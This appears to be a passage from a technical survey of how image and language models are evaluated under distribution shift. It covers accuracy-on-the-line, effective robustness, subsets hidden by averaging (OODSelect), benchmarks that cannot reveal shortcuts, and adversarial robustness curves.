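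Relative robustness was useful on video tests, where a classifier was counted as wrong if it failed on any of several neighbouring frames that looked alike to people. On one such test, classifiers trained to withstand tiny worst-case changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their average relative robustness was −8.5 points for one common network design. They lost less accuracy than the line predicted from their low ID accuracy, but ordinary versions of the same network still scored higher on the shifted test.

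Effective robustness on one test was also a poor predictor of effective robustness on another. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on artificially altered pictures and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. On ImageNet-A, a collection of pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, a single straight line didn't fit the results. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while among more accurate ones each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Residuals from a single line would have been meaningless, so evaluators need to look at the plot before calculating them.

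### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and several other tasks. They called the recurring pattern "accuracy on the line". The table gives the fit after probit scaling.

| Training data | Shifted test set | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | Repeated collection, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Repeated collection, ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
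| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs alone | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10.2, neural networks fell on the same line as far older methods, such as one that copies the label of the most similar training pictures. Changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training data only moved it along the line. A developer who reports better shifted accuracy after such a change may only have found a model that is more accurate on both test sets.

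Pretraining on other data changed the line relating shifted accuracy to in-distribution accuracy for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles help a model cope with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

The tumour data showed no precise linear relationship between ID and shifted accuracy. Models with 95% ID accuracy had shifted accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%, and averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. The 70.3% reported for the detector at the unseen hospital is therefore one value from a wide range, and ID accuracy barely helps predict it. The spread may be partly because slides from one hospital resemble one another. When the researchers imitated this by filling a CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few pictures,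 shifted accuracy became much more variable.

### Why the models might fall on a line

Standard theory bounds the difference between ID and shifted accuracy based on the distance between the two distributions. The points could lie anywhere within that bound, so the theory doesn't predict these lines.

Miller and colleagues derive a line for a simple case. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and the two classes form round clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, both with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ picks a class by the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma\|\theta\|)$, so the probit of its accuracy is simply $\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma\|\theta\|$, the distance from a cloud's centre to the classifier's boundary in units of the spread. Now let the shift multiply the spread by $\gamma$ and move the centre to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where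 $\Delta$ is a random direction and $\beta$ here is just a number. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt d$ because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, an ID accuracy of 97.7% becomes 91.9%, and 84.1% becomes 75.8%.

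The derivation also suggests two cases in which the line should fail. Pretraining data may contain information about $\Delta$, which can lift a model above the line. A shift may also change the shape of the clouds, not only their size. To test the second case, the researchers replaced the random noise in the table's last row with noise that had the same statistical shape as the CIFAR-10 pictures. The fit improved from 0.44 to 0.93, as the theory predicts, though real pictures are distributed very differently from two round clouds.

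Mania and Sra's explanation makes two assumptions, neither of which requires the data to have a particular shape. The first is that a more accurate model gets right nearly everything that a less accurate one gets right. The second is that the shift doesn't greatly change how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs among any three models.

Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on the in-distribution set, and the first assumption holds exactly. Then all three are right on 60% of the items, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. If these shares become 50%, 8% and 8% on the shifted set, the models score 50%, 58% and 66%, which lie on a straight line. If they instead become 50%, 40% and 0%, the scores are 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model is 20 points above the line through the other two. The second assumption excludes such extreme changes.

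A small shift does not by itself ensure a consistent relationship between models' accuracies on the two test sets. The models must also make similar mistakes. Mania and Sra show that if the three models made their mistakes independently, a shift no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 could change their scores to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%.

They checked the first assumption on their 66 classifiers. For every pair, the less accurate classifier was right and the more accurate one wrong on under 9% of the pictures, and for 76% of pairs the figure was under 5%. With a limit of 5% and the shift they measured for ImageNetV2, three models scoring 60%, 70% and 80% must all lie within 4.2 points of some line. This bound explains the rough linear trend but is too loose to explain a probit fit accurate to one point. They suspect that the excellent probit fit may be partly due to chance, and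 they leave open why models fail on the same items.

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) offers an even simpler explanation, though only as an illustration. If the two test sets contain easy and hard items in different proportions, and each classifier's accuracy on each type depends linearly on a single underlying skill level, then classifiers' overall accuracies on the two sets are linearly related.

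In all these accounts, the line depends on which models are compared as well as on the shift. A model trained on very different data may make different mistakes and lie off the line.

### Models with different training data

CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, seemed to be such a case. It can classify images without training on a task's labeled examples, and it had much higher effective robustness than ImageNet classifiers. But those comparisons used ImageNet as the ID test set, and ImageNet is itself somewhat shifted for CLIP, which was not trained on it.

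*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with CLIP-type models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. When the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models lay mostly above the ImageNet models and seemed more robust. The ImageNet models lay mostly above when the axis showed accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures instead. Each group looked more robust when the in-distribution test matched the other group's training data, because its score on that test was low relative to its general ability.

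Their solution is to use both ID test sets and fit a plane instead of a line. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the predicted shifted accuracy is given by

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x_1,x_2) = w_1\operatorname{logit}(x_1) + w_2\operatorname{logit}(x_2) + b,$$

and effective robustness is again the actual shifted accuracy minus the prediction. To fit the plane well, they also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets in various proportions.

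One comparison used 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, with CIFAR-10.2 as the shifted set. The ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points when CIFAR-10 was the only in-distribution set, but 0.6 points when ImageNet was added as a second. The average error in predicted shifted accuracy also fell, from 2.2 points to 0.95. A plane fitted to two in-distribution accuracies always fits at least as well as a line fitted to one, but one extra coefficient is unlikely to halve the error across 148 models by chance. The advantage of CLIP-type models also shrank in the corresponding tests.

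The method needs an ID test set for each source of training data, and these sets must be closer to all the models' training data than the shifted set is. For YFCC, Shi and colleagues had to create labels automatically by matching captions to category names. Effective robustness is also a narrower measure than a buyer usually needs. A model whose advantage comes entirely from broader training data will have an effective robustness near zero relative to the plane, but it may still be the best choice for the shifted task.

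### 172 pairs of datasets

Most of the precise lines come from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) studied a much wider range of datasets. Starting from nine network designs pretrained on ImageNet, they fine-tuned over 31,000 networks on other tasks, varying the settings and the amount of data. They formed 172 pairs of ID and shifted sets from 36 datasets, including pairs that compared photographs with sketches, or data from different wildlife cameras or hospitals.

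Only some of the pairs produced a rising line. In others, networks with almost the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, differed widely on the shifted data, so the points formed a vertical band. Sometimes every network did badly on the shifted set whatever its ID accuracy, which gave a flat band near zero. Sometimes the points formed a cloud with no clear trend. No pair produced a falling line.

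They then asked which measurement best predicts a network's error on shifted data. Among those that need only one dataset, ID error was the best predictor on average, ahead of accuracy on artificially corrupted images, resistance to worst-case changes and the quality of the network's confidence estimates. After they subtracted what ID accuracy already predicted, these other measures added little.

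Accuracy on a different shifted set from the same task was an even better predictor, and it did add information. A developer worried about a model's accuracy on sketches would learn more from a test on cartoons than from another test on photographs.

ImageNet also appeared to be a special case in the study. The networks' accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet followed their ordinary ImageNet accuracy almost perfectly, but this pattern did not hold for the other tasks. Wenzel and colleagues still advised developers to concentrate on improving ID accuracy, because they found no trend of shifted accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose.

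### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy

It is easy to construct a case where shifted accuracy falls in a straight line as ID accuracy rises. Suppose an animal's shape identifies it correctly 85% of the time in both test sets, while the background indicates the right answer for 95% of ID pictures and 30% of shifted ones. A model that answers a share $s$ of the pictures from the background and the rest from the shape scores $85 + 10s$ on ID data and $85 - 55s$ on shifted data. Shifted accuracy falls by 5.5 points for each point of ID accuracy gained, and a model that uses only the background has the best ID score, 95%, and the worst shifted score, 30%.

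Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in the tumour data. They started with ten networks of the same design that differed only in random seed. They retrained each network's last layer with ten more seeds, for one to ten passes through the training data, and plotted the results for each network separately. In nearly all cases, classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower shifted accuracy.

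The in-distribution (ID) accuracies covered only a narrow range, so the researchers widened it by also using a method that trains 24 classifiers at a time to rely on different features. Shifted accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

They also showed how an evaluation can hide the pattern. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the falling lines became a vertical band, like those in Wenzel and colleagues' study. Much of the trade-off happened during training, so using a fixed stopping point removed that part. Pooling the networks hid the rest, because the networks differed in overall shifted accuracy.

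Choosing models by ID accuracy has the same effect. In the example with backgrounds, a developer who keeps only the best ID model discards every model that relies on shape. If several teams do this and compare their winners, all the points lie near 95% on the horizontal axis, so no relationship can appear. Teney and colleagues describe a benchmark whose makers tuned every method for ID accuracy, obtained 98 to 99% for all of them, and reported no correlation between ID and shifted accuracy.

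The researchers found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, where models must tell water birds from land birds despite misleading backgrounds. There, ID accuracy and shifted accuracy often peaked at different points in training. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features as another possible cause of a negative correlation.

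This is consistent with the rising lines, since shifted accuracy can rise with ID accuracy across a broad range of weak and strong models but fall among the best models of one design. Even when results on a whole shifted test set closely follow a rising line, the relationship can reverse on subsets of it. Teney and colleagues say they can't estimate how common inverse patterns are, and their clearest examples come from a method designed to produce unusual classifiers. They also note that better methods beat their models on both tumour test sets, so the trade-off isn't a fixed limit. But their results undermine the advice to concentrate on ID accuracy, because studies that select models by ID accuracy couldn't have found the exceptions.

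### Tests on newer models

Using the line to predict a model's shifted accuracy requires labeled shifted data to fit it, as Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. They found that the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer often follows a similar line. Agreement can be measured without labels, so an evaluator can use it to estimate the accuracy line.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the agreement method and nine other prediction methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted test sets. They measured how well the predicted order of the models matched the true order, with 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. The agreement method scored 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.973 on ObjectNet, but 0.51 on new wildlife cameras, −0.64 on the tumour data and −0.53 on chest X-rays from a patient group that models handle badly. These results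 test accuracy on the line only indirectly, since the method could fail for other reasons, but the failures include the dataset on which Miller and colleagues found no line.

Yu and colleagues also warn against relying on $R^2$. In one of their plots, $R^2$ was 0.91 because a few very poor models stretched the range, while the rank correlation was only 0.48. An evaluator choosing among several good models needs to know how those models rank under shift, and a high $R^2$ across all models doesn't guarantee that in-distribution accuracy predicts that ranking.

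It is often unclear what counts as ID for language models, because they learn from huge collections of text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares losses on general text with losses on question-answering tests, without true pairs of ID and shifted sets. A model's loss is lower when it gives the correct text a higher probability. Across more than 6,000 saved versions of models, the two losses followed smooth curves. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, while changing the model's size or training settings had almost no effect. Even replacing the usual transformer design with a very different one, Mamba, had little effect. This fits the earlier findings that training data, more than design, determines which line a model is on. However, the models trained for the paper had only about 400 million parameters, and a curve for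 loss doesn't guarantee one for accuracy.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) assumes that fine-tuned language models with better in-distribution scores probably also do better on shifted tests. It therefore controls for in-distribution performance before testing whether success on one shifted set correlates with success on another. Otherwise, general ability could make scores on any two shifted tests seem related.

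A test from October 2026 found almost no relationship between two rankings of 18 models that answer questions about pictures. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, asked the models whether particular objects were present. They ranked the models by their errors on questions about random objects, and again by how often the models reported absent objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a room with a television. The rank correlation was −0.15. With only 18 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.35, but not near the values seen on ImageNetV2. The scoring may explain part of the mismatch, because the second ranking counts only false reports of an object and so penalises models that tend to answer yes.

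Mohammad and Younis predict a model's error by taking its error on ordinary questions and adding its extra error on misleading scenes, multiplied by the share of questions with misleading scenes. Two models' predicted errors can cross as that share grows, as with models A and B and the share $w$ of shifted use. The researchers tested the rule on new photographs from two collections, where the scenes were misleading for 80% of the questions. Choosing the model with the lowest error on ordinary questions gave an error of 30.4%, while choosing by the rule gave 18.8%. They had registered the same prediction of improvement for a third collection, COCO, but the rule did not help there.

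## What the average over a shifted test set conceals

Accuracy on a shifted test set is an average over many items, so a model with a higher average may still do worse on some of them. Suppose a shifted set has 1,000 items. Every model gets the same 600 right. On another 250, accuracy rises with a model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and on the last 150 it falls as ID accuracy rises.

| Items | Number | Weakest model gets right | Strongest model gets right |
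|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for every model | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Accuracy rises | 250 | 125 | 225 |
| Accuracy falls | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Whole set | 1,000 | 815 (81.5%) | 885 (88.5%) |

A plot of accuracy on the whole set would show only a rising line. But if the last 150 items are all X-rays of patients with one disease, the strongest model is the worst choice for those patients.

### Searching for the hidden items

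Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced OODSelect, a method that searches for such items without being told what they show. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted items each one got right. Write $Z_{ij}=1$ if model $i$ is right on item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $s_j=1$ if the subset includes item $j$. The accuracy of model $i$ on a subset of $S$ items is then

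$$a_i(s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j.$$

The search looks for the $S$ items that give the lowest correlation between the models' ID accuracies and their accuracies on the subset, both after probit scaling. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising line, and −1 means a falling one. Nobody could try every subset of 70,000 items, so the method gives each item a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce

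$$\text{corr}\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}),\,\Phi^{-1}(a(s))\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

The second term, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the total weight close to $S$. The researchers ran the search for many values of $S$ and counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset that showed a reversal on each shifted set.

| Shifted set | Largest subset | Share of set | Correlation, whole set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
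|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another institution | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs of objects from another collection | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
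| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Random subsets of the same sizes had correlations within 0.02 of those for the whole sets. Smaller selected subsets often showed a much stronger reversal, such as a correlation of −0.99 on a subset of 30,000 X-rays.

The last column uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. This holds for the X-rays and the comments, but not for hospital 5 and the sketches, where the rank correlation is positive. Those two falling lines therefore depend on a few unusual models. When measured by rank correlation, the largest subset that meets the limit has 15,000 images at hospital 5, about 10% of the set, and only 20 sketches.

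The size of a subset with a negative correlation can also mislead, because stronger models may do worse on only a few of its items. In the example with 1,000 items, suppose the 600 easy items are combined with the 150 on which accuracy falls. The weakest model gets 92% of these 750 items right and the strongest 88%. If the other models fall on a straight line between them, the correlation is −1 on three-quarters of the test set, even though stronger models do worse on only 15% of the test set. This can happen because a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is.

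In the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This can be true of a model's average accuracy over the subset, but it doesn't mean the model fails on 75% of the patients. With a correlation of −0.46, many models are also exceptions to the trend.

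### Does the search create the pattern?

Anyone searching tens of thousands of items could probably find some on which better models did worse by chance. To address this, Salaudeen and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of the models to the search, 20% to choosing among its results, and 20% to calculating the correlations they reported. If the search had merely exploited chance errors by the first group, the negative correlations should have disappeared in the last one.

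A random division can still put closely related models, such as two sizes of the same network, in both groups. The researchers therefore repeated the test with each family of network designs kept within one group. On the X-rays, which had the clearest reversal, the correlation changed in strength but stayed negative.

The result therefore holds for models that the search never used. It may not hold for new X-rays, because the researchers divided only the models. Another batch of X-rays from the same institution might contain a smaller share like these.

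Wrong labels are another possible cause, and testing new models can't rule them out. If an X-ray of a healthy patient is labeled "abnormal", a better model is more likely to answer "normal" and be marked wrong. Accuracy on mislabeled items therefore falls as models improve, whichever models are tested. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the items that most models got wrong, where label errors should be common, and found that the correlation was usually near zero. But it reached −0.44 on the 7,500 most-missed X-rays and −0.51 on the 500 most-missed images from hospital 5, so label errors may explain part of the reversal there.

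Models that classify pictures from written descriptions, without training on these datasets, provide further evidence against label errors as the main cause. On the selected subsets of the five image datasets, the correlation for these models was at least 0.62. If most of the selected items had wrong labels, the more accurate of these models should have lost points too. The positive correlation suggests the other models' failures come from something they learned from the ID training data. It doesn't show the description-based models are robust, since both test sets may be unfamiliar to them, or both may have been in their training data.

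### What the subsets contain

The wildlife photographs are the clearest example. The search selected images taken in infrared or with the animal partly hidden, and left out those that resembled the training data, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight. A model that relied on daylight scenes would do well on the images left out and badly on those selected.

Salaudeen and colleagues compared patients' records in the X-ray subset with those in the whole set. Disorders of the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the whole set, which implies a rate of about 38% in the remaining X-rays. X-rays with no abnormality made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the whole set, so a change in how common the labels were doesn't explain the reversal. The subset also differed in the patients' sex and race and in how often medical devices were visible. These differences help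 show which patients are at risk, but they don't identify the feature that misleads the models.

Most of the datasets have no such records, so the researchers asked other AI models to describe how the selected pictures differed from the training data. For the wildlife photographs, the answers included frost and motion blur, which are plausible, but for a collection of photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, they included "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues call this method inconsistent. Separate searches for subsets of different sizes chose many of the same items, which is evidence that the selections aren't arbitrary. Selecting the pictures that CLIP rated least similar to the training data didn't find the reversals.

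The conclusion depends on how often such reversals occur. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the full text that the positive correlation on whole shifted sets is "often" a product of averaging dissimilar items, but in their conference abstract they write only that it "can be". The weaker wording fits the results better, since the reversal covered most of one dataset and almost none of another.

### Shifted sets that can't reveal a shortcut

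A shortcut should help a model on ID data and hurt it on shifted data. Yet many benchmarks show accuracy on the line, and ordinary training often does as well as methods designed to avoid shortcuts. One explanation is that harmful shortcuts are rare. Another, proposed by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, is that the shifted sets don't change the shortcuts in a way that makes them harmful.

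The earlier example of animals and backgrounds shows how this can happen. There, the background indicated the right answer for 30% of shifted pictures. Call this percentage $b$ and let it vary, with the other numbers unchanged. A model that uses the background for a share $s$ of pictures then scores

$$\text{ID: } 85 + 10s, \qquad \text{shifted: } 85 + (b-85)s.$$

With $b = 30$, as before, the test exposes the shortcut. With $b = 90$, the background is less reliable than in the ID pictures but still more reliable than shape, which is right 85% of the time. A model that looks only at the background then scores highest on both sets, with 95% on the ID set and 90% on the shifted set. Using the shortcut therefore raises the score on the test that was meant to detect it, and the models lie on a rising line.

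Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive a condition that a shift must meet to reveal reliance on a shortcut. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, states a version of it in words. The shifted set must reverse the relationship between the shortcut and the label, or the shortcut's signal must be weak enough compared with the noise. In the simple example, that means $b$ must be below 85.

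Accuracy on the line disappears when the condition holds, so a shifted set that still shows it fails the condition. The researchers call such a set misspecified for testing reliance on shortcuts. They examined widely used datasets, including several from WILDS, and found that most were misspecified.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays that showed the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would still score well at a second hospital that also X-rays its patients after treatment. It would score poorly on X-rays taken before treatment, which are the ones doctors need help diagnosing.

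Stanford HAI reports the group's advice to prefer benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for events that change the usual relationships in the data, such as a pandemic. But a benchmark without a rising line isn't necessarily a good test of shortcuts, so an evaluator still needs some evidence about which shortcut it exposes. Sanyal and colleagues show that noisy data and irrelevant features can also break the line. The line also disappears if every model scores near chance.

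A misspecified set can still be useful. If doctors will use the model at the second hospital, its average accuracy there is worth knowing, whatever the model relies on. But that accuracy isn't evidence that the model would stay accurate if the shortcut stopped working. OODSelect is relevant here because a set that shows accuracy on the line as a whole may contain a subset that doesn't, and evaluators can test on that subset separately.

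### Several shifted sets for one task

Testing on more shifted sets also shows what a single average hides. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) tested image classifiers on shifts such as artistic renditions of objects, blurry photographs and pictures of shops in other countries. Some methods for improving robustness helped when textures and fine image details changed but not when the location did, and no tested method helped on every shift.

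*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, December 2025) asks a similar question about language models. The task is natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on a small number of examples from one dataset, and tested each model on that dataset and seven others. They removed the pairs labeled "neutral", which left two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

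The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from SNLI, a dataset based on picture captions. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI (many kinds of writing and speech) | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE (general) | 70.7 | 70.9 |
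| HANS (cases where simple rules fail) | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI (items people wrote to fool models) | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS (misleading paraphrases) | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Average of the seven shifted sets | 63.9 | 70.2 |

OPT would seem to generalise well if MNLI were the only shifted set, but to have learned nothing that transfers if PAWS were. It leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail and trails it by 20 on PAWS. The average, on which OLMo2 leads by 6 points, hides both differences.

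### Partial correlations between shifted sets

To control for general improvement during training, the researchers calculated *partial correlations*. They saved each model at many points during fine-tuning, called checkpoints, and measured its accuracy on all eight sets. For each shifted set $d$, they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts shifted accuracy from ID accuracy. They then subtracted the prediction from the actual score at each checkpoint $t$, which leaves a residual,

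$$e_t^d = s_t^{d} - f^d(s_t^{\text{id}}),$$

where $s_t^d$ is the accuracy on the shifted set and $s_t^{\text{id}}$ the accuracy on the ID set. The partial correlation between two shifted sets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals across the checkpoints:

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}).$$

Suppose the curves predict 60% on HANS and 68% on RTE for a checkpoint that scores 63% and 66%, so its residuals are +3 and −2 points. If most checkpoints that beat the prediction on HANS fall short on RTE, the partial correlation is negative. The residual resembles effective robustness, but it compares a model with itself at other stages of training instead of with other models.

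The researchers found no general pattern. The same two shifted sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Larger models didn't have consistently stronger correlations, and training on MNLI instead of SNLI made little difference. Using a more flexible curve instead of a straight line for the predictions also had little effect.

Part of this disagreement may be noise. OPT's accuracy was close to 50% on PAWS, ANLI and WNLI at every size. When a model is only guessing, its residuals mostly reflect luck, so they can't show whether an ability transfers from one set to another. Successive checkpoints from the same run also resemble each other, so they give less evidence than the same number of separate models. The accuracies in the table don't have this second weakness, and differences of 16 and 20 points are much larger than the variation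 between training runs.

The study covers one task, at most 128 training examples and models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers also couldn't establish whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining. Larger models with more training might behave more consistently. Even so, the results show that a good score on one shifted set doesn't guarantee a good score on another for the same task.

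### Which shifted sets reveal known shortcuts

If shifted test sets disagree, an evaluator needs some way to decide which to trust. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared results on shifted sets with direct measurements of how much models rely on shortcuts. The researchers studied models that answer a question by picking out words from a passage, all trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task. Five were among the most downloaded models of this kind, and the researchers trained the others themselves.

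Earlier research had identified several shortcuts in such models. For example, a model may choose words close to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, then calculated how much accuracy dropped from the first group to the second. They ranked the models by their average reliance on five shortcuts and compared this ranking with the one from each test set.

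They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the share in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

| Test set | $\tau$ with the shortcut ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | about 90% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | about 88% |
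| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | about 62% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | about 55% |

Ranking models by their NaturalQuestions scores was little better than a random order. The ID test agreed with the shortcut ranking much more closely than two of the five shifted sets did. This comparison somewhat favours the ID test, because the researchers also used SQuAD's validation questions to measure the shortcuts. With so few models, the differences among the top four sets may not be reliable, but the gap between them and the bottom two is large.

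A test set can rank models well overall and still put the wrong one first. NewsQA ordered most pairs of models correctly, but the model it ranked first relied on shortcuts 23% more, on average, than the least reliant model. The top model on NaturalQuestions was an equally poor choice.

One possible reason is that the shifted sets contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD, so a model can use them on both. To check this, Štefánik and colleagues trained the same network on each dataset and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts. When the shortcuts didn't work, accuracy fell by an average of 3.2% after training on SQuAD, 15.3% after training on TriviaQA, 16.2% after training on SearchQA, and about 3% after training on each of the other three datasets. Several datasets therefore share these shortcuts, which is consistent with the argument about misspecified benchmarks.

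But shared shortcuts don't explain which sets make good tests. The network trained on TriviaQA learned to rely heavily on shortcuts, yet TriviaQA scores gave the best ranking of the models. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format matters more. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections, and NaturalQuestions passages contain references within the text, so scores on these sets may largely measure how well a model handles unfamiliar formatting.

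Averaging the five shifted sets gave a $\tau$ of 0.76, slightly lower than TriviaQA alone, so adding more sets to an average doesn't necessarily make it a better guide to shortcuts. The researchers could identify the informative sets only because they already knew which shortcuts to look for. TriviaQA's good result on these five shortcuts is weak evidence that it would reveal one nobody has found yet.

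## Comparing models at several radii or severities

Most shifted test sets have only one strength of shift, such as one level of noise. A model that performs well under faint noise may fail under heavy noise. If evaluators test two models at several strengths and their score curves cross, which model is better depends on the strength of the shift.

### The robustness curve

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, defined the curve for worst-case changes to an input. An evaluator chooses a way of measuring distance, $d$, and a radius, $\varepsilon$. The classifier $f$ fails on an example if any input within that radius gets a wrong label. Its *robust error* is the share of examples on which it fails:

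$$R(\varepsilon) = P\big(\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon \text{ and } f(x')\neq y\big).$$

Robust accuracy is $1-R(\varepsilon)$, and a robustness curve plots either quantity against the radius.

At radius zero only the original input is allowed, so robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. If the examples come from the training distribution, the left end of the curve is ID accuracy, and the drop from there to any other point is the gap for changes up to that size. Robust accuracy can't rise as the radius grows, because a larger radius allows every change that a smaller one does.

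Norms are the usual way to measure how far a changed picture is from the original. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so a radius of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the $\ell_0$ norm is the number of values that change.

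Shifts such as fog or noise have levels of severity instead of a radius. The evaluator applies the shift at each level and plots ordinary accuracy, with the unaltered ID test set as level 0. These curves show accuracy under typical changes, not the worst possible ones, and accuracy can rise again at higher levels.

### Searching for errors

Nobody can try every possible change to a picture, so evaluators search for harmful ones. They can run a separate search within each radius on a grid. A common method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the picture in small steps. Each step goes in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, and if the picture leaves the allowed radius, PGD moves it back inside.

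Alternatively, a search can look for the smallest change that causes an error on each example. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use this method to draw the whole curve at once. If the search finds a distance $d_i$ for example $i$, robust accuracy on $n$ examples is

$$1-R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : d_i > \varepsilon\}.$$

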